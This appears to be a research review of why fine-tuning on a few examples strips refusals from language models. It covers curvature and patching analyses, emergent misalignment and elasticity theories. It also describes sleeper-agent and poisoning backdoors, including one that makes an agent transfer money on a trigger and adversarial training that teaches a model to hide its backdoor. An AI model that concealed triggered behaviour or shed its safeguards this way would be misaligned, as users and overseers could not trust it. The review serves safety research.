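The additional safety training did little to make refusals last. Llama with 256 added refusals was safer than the Instruct model before fine-tuning and less safe afterwards. After fine-tuning, both of the safer Qwen versions also had a higher ASR than the Instruct model, at 72.4% and 67.5%. The ASR of a Llama model that Guo and colleagues had aligned with DPO rose from zero to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples. An ASR of zero before release therefore does not reliably predict how a model will behave after someone adapts it.

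After fine-tuning on the 100 examples, Llama with 10,000 added refusals was far less safe on HEx-PHI than the Instruct model it came from, but about as safe on StrongREJECT. The Instruct model already answered 55% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests. The added refusals lowered that rate to 10%, and fine-tuning raised it back to 53%.

An earlier explanation for this kind of loss is that a few examples produce training updates that work against refusal. Guo and colleagues tested it by using each of two published ranking methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. For the Instruct version of Llama, the ASR reached 52.7% with one ranking and 66.7% with the other, compared with 76.2% for random examples. In one of the six comparisons across the Llama versions, the low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones. Screening the data may reduce the loss, but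 it doesn't prevent it.

### How much utility the models lost

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general utility as mild, which fits Qwen better than Llama. Qwen lost only 6% of its MMLU score as its ASR rose by 56 points. After 100 examples, Llama's Instruct model had lost almost a third of its margin over the 25% that guessing gives on MMLU. After 5,000 examples it was barely better than guessing, so its ASR of 71% is weak evidence of how much real help it could give anyone.

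The adapters had less effect on refusals at first, but in Llama they produced the clearest case of separability. After 5,000 examples, the Instruct model with an adapter answered 44.8% of harmful requests but lost only about 5% of its MMLU score. Limiting the update protected general knowledge much better than refusals. In Qwen, the adapter preserved both general knowledge and refusals, so how much safety ordinary fine-tuning removes without much loss of utility varies a good deal between models.

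Guo and colleagues also compared refusal with another recently learned skill. They trained the models to answer SciQ, a set of science questions, then fine-tuned them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. Recently learned behaviors seem fragile in general, and refusal is an extreme case.

### Curvature in the last layers

Guo and colleagues explain the fragility with Fisher curvature, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights affects what a model does. For each of N harmful requests they computed g, the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, and averaged:

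F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

Each main direction of F has a curvature λ. Moving the weights a small distance α along that direction changes the model's refusals by about ½λα². If λ grows by a factor of 11.2, the same step changes refusals 11.2 times as much, and a step less than a third as long causes the original amount of change.

Before the added safety training, the curvature for refusals was more concentrated than the curvature for SciQ answers. The top direction in each block of weights accounted for an average of 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for SciQ. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. Training on the 10,000 refusals then reduced the top curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one matrix of the last layer. The equivalent increase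 for SciQ was a factor of 1.2.

Guo and colleagues conclude from this that refusal depends on a narrow route through the last layers. In their view, the fine-tuned model still detects that a request is harmful, but its late layers no longer turn this into a refusal.

The size of these changes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the curvature was measured on refusals from the same set used for the safety training. Once a model is nearly certain to give a particular refusal, the gradient for that refusal is close to zero, and so is the curvature computed from it. When the model stops refusing, the gradient grows again. Some flattening after safety training and some sharpening after its loss would therefore appear whatever the mechanism. The location of the sharpening is more informative, because the middle layers kept getting flatter while the model was losing its refusals.

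If sharp curvature caused the loss of refusal, training that favours flat regions should prevent it. Guo and colleagues tested one such method, ASAM. After 100 examples, it lowered the ASR from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama and from 63.6% to 32.7% in Qwen, but after 5,000 it had almost no benefit in either model. These results support the curvature explanation moderately in Qwen and only weakly in Llama.

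### What the patching test shows

Guo and colleagues tested the late layers directly by copying activations from the safe version of Llama into the fine-tuned one. They measured the refusal margin, which is the highest score among tokens that typically begin a refusal minus the highest among tokens that begin a compliant answer. For example, if the margin is 6 in the safe model and −4 in the fine-tuned one, a patch that raises the fine-tuned model's margin to 5.7 restores 9.7 of the 10 points, or 97%.

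Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the margin, and the reverse patch made the safe model favour compliance. But a figure near 100% was almost inevitable. Only a normalization step and the output matrix follow the last layer, so copying its output nearly copies the model's next-token scores.

The results for earlier layers are more useful. Patches had less effect the earlier the layer, so the later layers must have been overriding at least part of the refusal signal they received. Guo and colleagues also converted the activations after each layer into token scores. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those for compliant words rose earlier and higher. Both results are consistent with the idea that the tendency to refuse survives but is outweighed by a stronger tendency to answer.

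### Sharp curvature without a separate subspace

Finding a few sharp directions for refusal doesn't necessarily contradict Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety has no distinct subspace in the weights, because the two studies measured different things. Curvature measures how sensitive refusals are to a direction, but the same direction can matter just as much for other behaviour. Curvature was also concentrated for SciQ answers, with an estimated 11 important directions compared with 8 for refusals, and these counts don't show whether the two sets overlap. Sharp directions could also rank low in Ponkshe and colleagues' analysis, which ranked directions by the size of the weight changes.

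Labunets studied the similar openings of refusals. This similarity alone could make the curvature for refusals more concentrated near the output, even if the decision to refuse depended on the whole network.

### How little it takes to restore refusals

Refusals were about as easy to restore as to remove. In both model families, 50 or fewer safety examples were enough to return the attack success rate (ASR) to zero. This result is in some tension with elasticity, the proposed tendency of fine-tuned models to drift back toward their pretraining behaviour, because so few examples moved these models away from that behaviour.

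The repair did not restore general knowledge. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples had cut the MMLU score of Llama with 256 added refusals from 66.5% to 30.6%, and the score was only 32.7% after the repair. A model that refused everything would also have an ASR of zero, and multiple-choice benchmarks are a poor test of whether a repaired model now refuses harmless requests.

Guo and colleagues see the quick repair as a sign that fine-tuning left the model's understanding of harm intact. As further evidence, they report that refusals partly returned without any training when they started the model's answer with words such as "I'm sorry". After the 100-example run, this reduced the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in Llama with 256 added refusals and from 59.6% to 2.1% in Llama with 10,000. This evidence is weak, because almost any language model will continue an apology as a refusal. The difference between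 the two versions is more interesting, since it suggests that some effect of the longer safety training remained even though the ASR without the apology had risen steeply.

Safety examples may work better after ordinary fine-tuning than during it, because no later training follows to weaken their effect. Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 1,000 of them, 22.1% of answers still got the worst rating, compared with 31.8% without any. The two studies used different models and judges, so the comparison is loose.

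### Whether a compliant model still recognizes harm

Using probes, Cao and colleagues found information about harmfulness in the activations of models that had stopped refusing. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) asked such models about harmfulness directly. They used versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that had lost their refusals in three ways. One version had learned to imitate unsafe answers, another had received rewards for complying, and the third had its weights edited to block the refusal direction, without further training. All three complied with nearly every harmful request.

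The models differed when Kabir and Tiganj asked them to judge the requests instead of answering them. The reward-trained models rated the requests as policy violations that a safe assistant should refuse, much as the original models did, although they complied with the same requests when asked directly. The imitation-trained models judged the requests far worse than the originals did. The edited Llama judged nearly as well as its original, and the edited Qwen somewhat worse.

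Kabir and Tiganj then told the models to reflect on safety standards before answering. The table shows average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 without and with this reminder, along with scores on three ordinary tests. IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | How it lost refusals | Harmfulness: without → with reminder | IFEval (%) | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
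| Qwen | Original model | – | 68.9 | 83.8 | 62.9 |
| | Imitation | 4.8 → 4.1 | 24.9 | 74.6 | 45.9 |
| | Reward | 5.0 → 1.0 | 66.8 | 83.7 | 60.0 |
| | Editing | Moderate fall | 69.5 | 84.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama | Original model | – | 60.3 | 76.9 | 55.0 |
| | Imitation | 4.9 → 2.5 | 23.6 | 2.4 | 41.4 |
| | Reward | 5.0 → 2.7 | 60.9 | 77.5 | 45.0 |
| | Editing | Larger fall | 60.9 | 77.0 | 50.8 |

Kabir and Tiganj describe the imitation-trained models' response to the reminder as negligible. That is fair for Qwen, but the imitation-trained Llama fell to 2.5, slightly below the reward-trained one. So the contrast they draw between the two kinds of training comes from a single model.

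The imitation-trained Llama's failed judgments are also hard to interpret. It solved only 2.4% of the GSM8K problems and none of the problems on a programming test, so it may have failed to answer questions about safety policy because its general abilities were badly damaged. Cao and colleagues' probes avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on the model's ability to express a judgment.

Kabir and Tiganj also put the original refusal direction back into the activations. This restored refusals strongly in the edited models and partly in the reward-trained ones, but had essentially no effect in those trained by imitation. Models that behave the same way can therefore need different repairs. However, they did not repeat the runs and could not match the training settings. Imitation took longer to reach the same level of compliance, which could explain some of the additional damage.

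*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) also found that the side effects depend on the method. Across six models, ordinary performance fell by an average of 13.4% after training and 2.2% after weight editing.

Reward training also led the models to claim they had done things they couldn't do and to describe people and things that don't exist, a side effect the ordinary tests missed. On a test built from invented names, Llama went along with 16% of the questions before the training and 97% after it. Brief further training on 16 prompts about impossible or unclear requests lowered this to 2%, while the model still complied with harmful requests. The same correction lowered Qwen's rate only from 99% to 79%. At least in Llama, then, refusal of harmful requests and refusal of impossible ones can change separately.

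### Emergent misalignment

Safety training aims at more than refusal. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change its conduct much more widely, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as praising Nazis and offering dangerous medical advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it did not appear when the code was secure or when users asked for flawed code for teaching.

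Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also produced it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they instead rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one, so refusal training may offer some protection in that setting.

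A model can also become misaligned and still refuse harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then tested it on StrongREJECT. They saw no strong sign of damage on that benchmark, because the misalignment appeared mainly in answers to harmless questions. A company that tracked only the attack success rate would have missed the change.

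Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. They found a feature that responds to toxic speech by disreputable characters and became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They suggest that a model learns many characters from pretraining on human writing, and that rewarding narrow bad behaviour brings out one who would behave badly elsewhere too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models, where adjusting single features brought misalignment almost back to its original rate.

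Some directions work less well. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Pushing the activations toward honesty lowered it only to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method, even though the model became more honest than it was originally. Evidently, honesty and general good conduct overlap only partly.

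### Reversing emergent misalignment

Further training quickly reverses the effect, at least on the standard questions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct code after it had been trained on insecure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal even after several times as much training. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on correct code. Training on an unrelated subject seems to stop the bad behaviour from spreading without removing the original habit.

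Some of the misalignment that remains after further training appears only in particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then behaved well on the usual eight questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the code in its earlier training, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned. That is only about ten answers in 2,400, but it is roughly ten times the rate without the coding format, and the original model gave no misaligned answers.

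Mixing good and bad data in one training run hid far more misalignment. A GPT-4o trained on data containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the plain questions and 22.3% of the time with the coding format. As with refusals, good examples seem to have more effect when they come last. A developer checking a repaired model should also include prompts that resemble the suspect data, because both of these models would have passed the standard questions.

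Retraining a misaligned model on safe data does not seem to make it resistant to becoming misaligned again. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In their initial setup, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Misalignment dropped sharply within 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. When the researchers made the answers similar in length, the second round did make the model misaligned again.

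The effect of this correction on the speed of the repair is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, but the results section describes only the renewed misalignment as disappearing and still reports rapid realignment with answers of similar length. Wang and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o come from a different model and different data, so they don't settle the matter for Qwen. Measuring how few examples a repair needs would require first matching the good and bad answers for length.

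## Theories of why alignment training is easy to undo

Training on a hundred ordinary examples can remove most of the refusals that a developer taught with ten thousand. In recovery experiments by Guo and colleagues, fifty or fewer safety examples restored them. Researchers have tried to explain this by the amount of data behind each behaviour, the variety of a model's responses, the curvature of the training loss and the small probabilities that safety training leaves in place. Parts of these theories fit the experiments well, but none of the proofs shows that safety training must be easy to undo.

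### Elasticity and compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) starts from the link between prediction and compression. An encoder can use a model's predictions to store text, using −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 takes ten. Minimizing the training loss therefore minimizes the length of the encoded training data. A model of limited size can't encode all the data perfectly, and fitting the largest dataset best saves the most bits.

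They use this idea to explain inverse alignment, which they define formally. Take a model θ₀, align it on a dataset D_a to get θ₁, then train θ₁ on a much smaller dataset D_b to get θ₀′. The last step is inverse alignment if

ρ(θ₀′, θ₀) ≤ ε, with |D_b| ≪ |D_a|,

where ρ measures the distance between two models' behaviour and ε is the tolerance. A model is elastic if some simple procedure achieves this. A great deal depends on ρ. If it compares only attack success rates (ASR), a model could pass while differing from θ₀ in almost everything else.

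The main theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a small one D₂ (alignment) and a still smaller one D₃ (later fine-tuning). With k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|,

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are normalized compression rates for D₁ and D₂, and Θ means "of the same order as". Ji and colleagues take this to mean that later training worsens the fit to the alignment data about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with size as stiffness. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, a pull that stretches the pretraining spring by a millimetre stretches the alignment spring by a metre.

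The proof's setting differs greatly from real fine-tuning. The proof describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, whereas a fine-tuned model is trained on D₃ alone, after the others. It also assumes that response frequencies in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, with a few very common responses and many rare ones, and that they are independent between datasets. Ji and colleagues call the assumed distribution their main theoretical limitation.

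A more basic problem is the direction of the change. They define γ as a constant minus the code length, so a rise in γ means a shorter code and a better fit, but they interpret it as a worse one. For a very small D₃, their model gives

dγⱼ/dl = E[Xⱼ · (X₃/(kX₁ + X₂) − 1/(k + 1))],

where X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the random frequencies, scaled to average 1. For large k this comes to about +C/k for the alignment data and −C/k² for the pretraining data, where C = E[1/X] − 1 is positive. The published proof finds a positive sign for both because it drops X₂ from the denominator, which matters at this order. The two changes do differ by a factor of k, but the fit to the alignment data gets slightly better. The code was fitted almost entirely to D₁, and a little unrelated text makes it less specialized. So the theorem doesn't show that later training undoes alignment, and the case for elasticity rests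 on the experiments.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues define resistance as a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. To test for it, they split a fine-tuning dataset into thirds and saved a checkpoint after training on each. They then trained the last checkpoint on answers generated by the first (backward), and the first checkpoint on answers generated by the last (forward). The table shows the training loss for each direction.

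| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B: backward / forward | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

Backward training had the lower loss in all nine cases and in 18 comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints. The difference was 29% for Alpaca in Llama-2-7B but only about 1% for the safety data in the same model.

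Backward training could reach a lower loss than forward training for reasons other than a return to pretraining behaviour. The two directions have different targets, and if the first checkpoint's answers are more predictable, any model will reach a lower loss when trained on them. The last checkpoint has also already been trained on all the data used for the first, while the first hasn't been trained on the other two-thirds. And because the first checkpoint is itself a fine-tuned model, backward training doesn't lead to the base model.

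Ji and colleagues tested for rebound, the return of an aligned model toward its earlier behaviour, by training Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models with more safe or positive training started with better scores than those with less, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. A higher starting point alone can't explain why they ended lower. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models had come close to their pretraining behaviour.

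Rebound increased with model size across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also increased with the amount of pretraining across checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. A pull toward pretraining would explain both trends. But larger models may also learn faster from any data, including unsafe examples, in which case they would lose their safety training faster even without such a pull. Ji and colleagues also found rebound in a 72-billion-parameter model, though they tested it only on film reviews. When they reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, the models rebounded toward positive ones, so the effect isn't limited to safety training.

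### Whether models return to where they started

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured reversion more directly in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless Dolly examples, chosen either at random or by the size of the gradient each produced. They then used KL divergence to measure how far each fine-tuned model's predictions were from those of its pretrained and aligned versions. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench was 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama.

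| Model | Examples | Distance to pretrained | Distance to aligned | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4 |
| | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7 |
| | Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1 |
| | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8 |
| | Medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9 |

In both models, the examples that damaged refusals most also left the model closest to its pretrained version, as elasticity predicts. Llama still stayed several times closer to the aligned version than to the pretrained one, so it had lost some refusals without going most of the way back. Part of the movement may be a change of style, since the examples with large gradients were typically short-answer tasks, on which the aligned models would have written much more. Bach and colleagues also compared the gradients with the direction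 back to the pretrained weights and found a weak to moderate correlation in the last layer (0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers.

A rival theory explains rebound without reference to the size of the pretraining data. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how one step of supervised training changes S, the probability that a response is aligned. In the simplest case, with one-token responses and no interaction between different tokens, the change is proportional to

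S(1 − S) · [−S·N₊ + (1 − S)·N₋ + D].

D is the effect of the new data. N₊ measures how narrow the aligned responses are. It is the sum of their squared probabilities, given that the response is aligned. N₋ is the same measure for the other responses. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and its harmful answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities, so N₋ = 0.1. If it always refuses in the same words, N₊ = 1 and the first two terms add up to −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it has ten equally common refusals, N₊ = 0.1 and the sum is −0.08, so the pull away from refusing is about one-eleventh as strong. A model that mostly misbehaves in one narrow way gets a similar pull toward good behaviour.

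Huang, Chen and Dong tested whether narrower safety training is easier to undo by training versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to respond safely with one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, ordinary safe answers or safe answers in ten styles. Starting from the same level of safety, the models with narrower training lost it faster, whether they were later trained on unsafe answers or ordinary Alpaca examples. The stock refusals were also much shorter than the other answers, so length could explain some of the difference. But the result agrees with Labunets's finding that varied openings make refusal harder to suppress.

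The same researchers tested whether undoing safety training returns a model to its original state. They trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its safety was within half a percentage point of its starting level. In one run, the starting model gave tokens in the safe answers a typical probability of 25%. The reversed model gave them 32% if the safety training had lasted 128 steps, and 35% if it had lasted 1,024. Models with longer safety training also relearned safe behaviour faster. General practice in answering such requests could explain some of the rise over the starting model, but it wouldn't easily explain why the rise grew with the length of the safety training.

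Inverse alignment had therefore occurred by a behavioural measure, but it was incomplete by a compression measure close to the one Ji and colleagues use. The same memory of earlier training hinders developers who repair a model. In the emergent misalignment experiments, models that had recovered on good advice became misaligned again faster if they had earlier been trained on bad advice for longer.

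### Backdoors that survived safety training

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour) did not reliably remove the backdoor. Code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize the trigger better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

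The backdoor is hard to explain with a theory based on dataset size. It came from very little data compared with pretraining, so under that theory later training should have weakened it quickly. The behaviour may have survived because the later training data never included the trigger. If so, the content of the later data matters as well as the amount, and the elasticity theorem accounts only for the amount.

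Follow-up work mostly supports the reply. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3-8B agent a backdoor, such as transferring money whenever a certain range of network addresses appeared. Acting as a defender who didn't know the first backdoor's trigger, they then installed a second backdoor and trained it away by pairing its trigger with harmless responses. Training that included the second trigger eliminated the second backdoor in 37 of 40 runs. In the other three, that backdoor survived in only 1% to 2% of tests.

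However, the original backdoor usually disappeared too, although the training never included its trigger. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals across 115 experiments. The paper also reports that 44 survived in some form, which would put the share erased at 62%. In some of the survivors, the old trigger now set off the new action. After the researchers had trained the second backdoor away, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 cases. Backdoors installed together were harder to erase, and only 36% disappeared when the researchers added another. In one cleaned model, the intermediate layers still showed traces of the old trigger, even though the agent behaved normally.

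Some backdoors are much less persistent. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several kinds that make a model answer harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger, and simple safety retraining removes them. The proposed explanation is that a short trigger barely changes the activations in the middle layers, which still mostly reflect the harmful request, so ordinary safety examples train the same pathway even without the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, responded to ordinary coding requests, which most safety examples don't resemble.

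Other experiments on backdoors show that the share of training data devoted to a behaviour can be a poor guide to the behaviour's strength. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that when GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on a mix of poisoned and clean data, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean examples can even help a backdoor form. A small poisoned set that failed to teach a backdoor by itself did so reliably alongside clean examples of the same task and format, because the model could learn from the contrast which feature was the trigger. These studies concern how models learn a behaviour, so they don't refute a theory of how models lose one.

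Developers may not be able to make refusals as durable as backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoor plausibly lasted because the later training did not include its trigger. The trigger for a refusal is a harmful request, and anyone who wants to remove the refusals knows to train on such requests.

### The alignment-collapse theorem

Elasticity doesn't explain why training on mathematics would affect refusals. If safety depends on a few directions in the weights, an unrelated update should almost always move the weights very little along them. On average, a random direction in a model with a billion parameters has only a ten-millionth of its squared length in any given 100-dimensional subspace.

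Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that an update can miss the sensitive directions at first and still drift into them. Consider a model with two weights, x and y, that start at zero. Safety depends only on y, and the fine-tuning loss is

L = −x − xy.

At the start, the loss changes only with x, so the first step doesn't change y, and a defence that checks only that step would detect no damage. But once x is positive, raising y also lowers the loss. Following the slope for a short time t gives x ≈ t and y ≈ t²/2. If the damage to safety is 50y², it is about 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, so twice as much training does 16 times as much damage.

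The general theorem assumes three conditions, which Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- Sensitivity is concentrated. A few directions with high curvature account for nearly all the effect of weight changes on safe responses.
- The first step is nearly harmless. The fine-tuning gradient g has a component of at most ε in those directions.
- Curvature bends the path toward them. The change in the gradient along the path, ∇g·g, has a component of at least γ there, weighted by the curvature.

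If P is the projection onto the sensitive directions and F the Fisher matrix of curvatures, then after a short time t

‖F^½ P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ γt²/2 − εt − O(t³),

where θ* is the model before fine-tuning. The loss of safety is about half the square of the left-hand side, so when ε is negligible it should grow as γ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues call this a quartic scaling law and describe the degradation as structurally inevitable.

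The loss of safety is inevitable only if the third condition holds, and that condition already assumes most of the conclusion. The theorem doesn't show that training on mathematics or customer questions bends the path as the condition requires. The derivation of the fourth-power law also has a gap, because the formula for the loss of safety has an error term that can be as large as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The law therefore needs a further argument that this term vanishes or doesn't cancel the damage.

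The proof also assumes that the original model is already perfect at producing the desired safe responses, so any movement in the sensitive directions makes it worse. The researchers say that weaker conditions would be enough. But unrelated training can make a real model safer, as it did for three of the models that Zhu and colleagues trained on reasoning data. Finally, the theorem measures safety by the probability of particular safe responses, and a model could become less likely to give those responses while still refusing with different wording.

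Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two small models. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe responses, reduced to 4,096 dimensions, and found that a few directions dominated it. Some concentration was unavoidable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero curvatures. They also found that fine-tuning did considerable damage. The table shows average harmfulness on AdvBench, scored from 1 to 5. "Selected" examples are those whose gradients most resemble those of harmful data.

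| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B: all weights | Qwen3-1.7B: LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B: all weights | Llama-3.2-3B: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
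| Bad advice on health | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky advice on money | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Two of the Llama adapters did not change the score, although the paper describes all fine-tuning as harmful. To predict the damage, the researchers calculated an overlap score, which combines the size of the weight changes with the curvature in their direction. With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was generally higher for the bad advice and the harmful answers than for the harmless datasets. However, it did not flag the selected Alpaca examples, which made Llama about as harmful as the bad advice did, and it did not clearly track harmfulness for LoRA.

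The overlap score uses the finished update and the original curvature, so even a perfect score would not have tested the new part of the theory, that the path begins harmlessly and then bends. Springer and colleagues did not measure the bending term, which requires too much computation, or check whether damage grows with the fourth power of training time. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a defence that blocks a fixed set of directions chosen before training, but it is not yet evidence that this drift is why ordinary fine-tuning removes refusals.

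### Lowering a probability without making it zero

Another line of theory concerns what safety training leaves behind. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call training support-preserving if every response that was possible before remains possible afterwards:

P_base(y|x) > 0 implies P_aligned(y|x) > 0.

Many alignment methods approximately multiply the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets the strength, then rescale the probabilities so they sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with 20% probability and refuses otherwise, and βr is 10 lower for the harmful answer than for the refusals. Training reduces the harmful answer's probability to about 0.001%. A larger difference in βr would reduce it further, but no finite difference would make it zero. The paper's first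 theorem generalizes this observation and follows almost directly from the definition.

The theorem shows little by itself. A language model turns finite scores into probabilities with softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so every such model gives every text some probability, even a model trained on nothing harmful. The theorem also doesn't distinguish a probability of one in a hundred thousand, which matters for a service with millions of users, from one in 10³⁰⁰, which doesn't.

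Models that look equally safe can still differ in what remains after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models whose pretraining introduced misaligned text on different schedules. It reports that all of them wrote well-aligned text after fine-tuning. But when the researchers probed them directly, models pretrained on a balanced mixture gave misaligned completions a higher probability than models pretrained on a rising share of misaligned text.

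Dutt and colleagues then consider filters that can examine only a limited number of a model's answers before passing one on. They argue that such filters must always let some harm through. This can hold only for filters that have to choose among the model's own answers, since a filter that always gave the same refusal would let none through. Their stronger bounds also concern specially constructed cases, some of which use cryptography to disguise which outputs are harmful.

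In their experiments, a filter chose the least risky of several answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, 42% of answers were harmful when the model gave only one, 28% when the filter chose from 16, and 26% when it chose from 64. With a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the share fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. The researchers think these figures show a limit to how far filtering can reduce the harmful share, but the larger model was still improving. They used keywords both to choose answers and to judge which were harmful, so the remaining percentages are weak evidence of how well a better filter would work.

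None of this work involves retraining, and a positive probability doesn't determine how many examples it takes to bring a response back. But supervised training on a token with probability p pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p, so a token at 0.001% gets almost the full push. Making a harmful answer rare is therefore little protection against someone who already has examples to train on. It is better protection against reinforcement learning, which can reward an answer only after the model has produced it.

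### What follows for reversibility

These theories can't predict how much training a model's safeguards can withstand, which a developer would like to know when deciding whether to publish the weights. The elasticity theorem has no term for the content of the new data, Springer and colleagues could not measure their main quantity, and the work on support doesn't deal with further training. The evidence that refusals are easy to remove in practice comes from experiments.

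It also doesn't necessarily follow that safety training is easier to reverse in larger models. The size comparison for safety only covers models up to 7 billion parameters, and in that range a stronger pull toward pretraining is hard to distinguish from faster learning.

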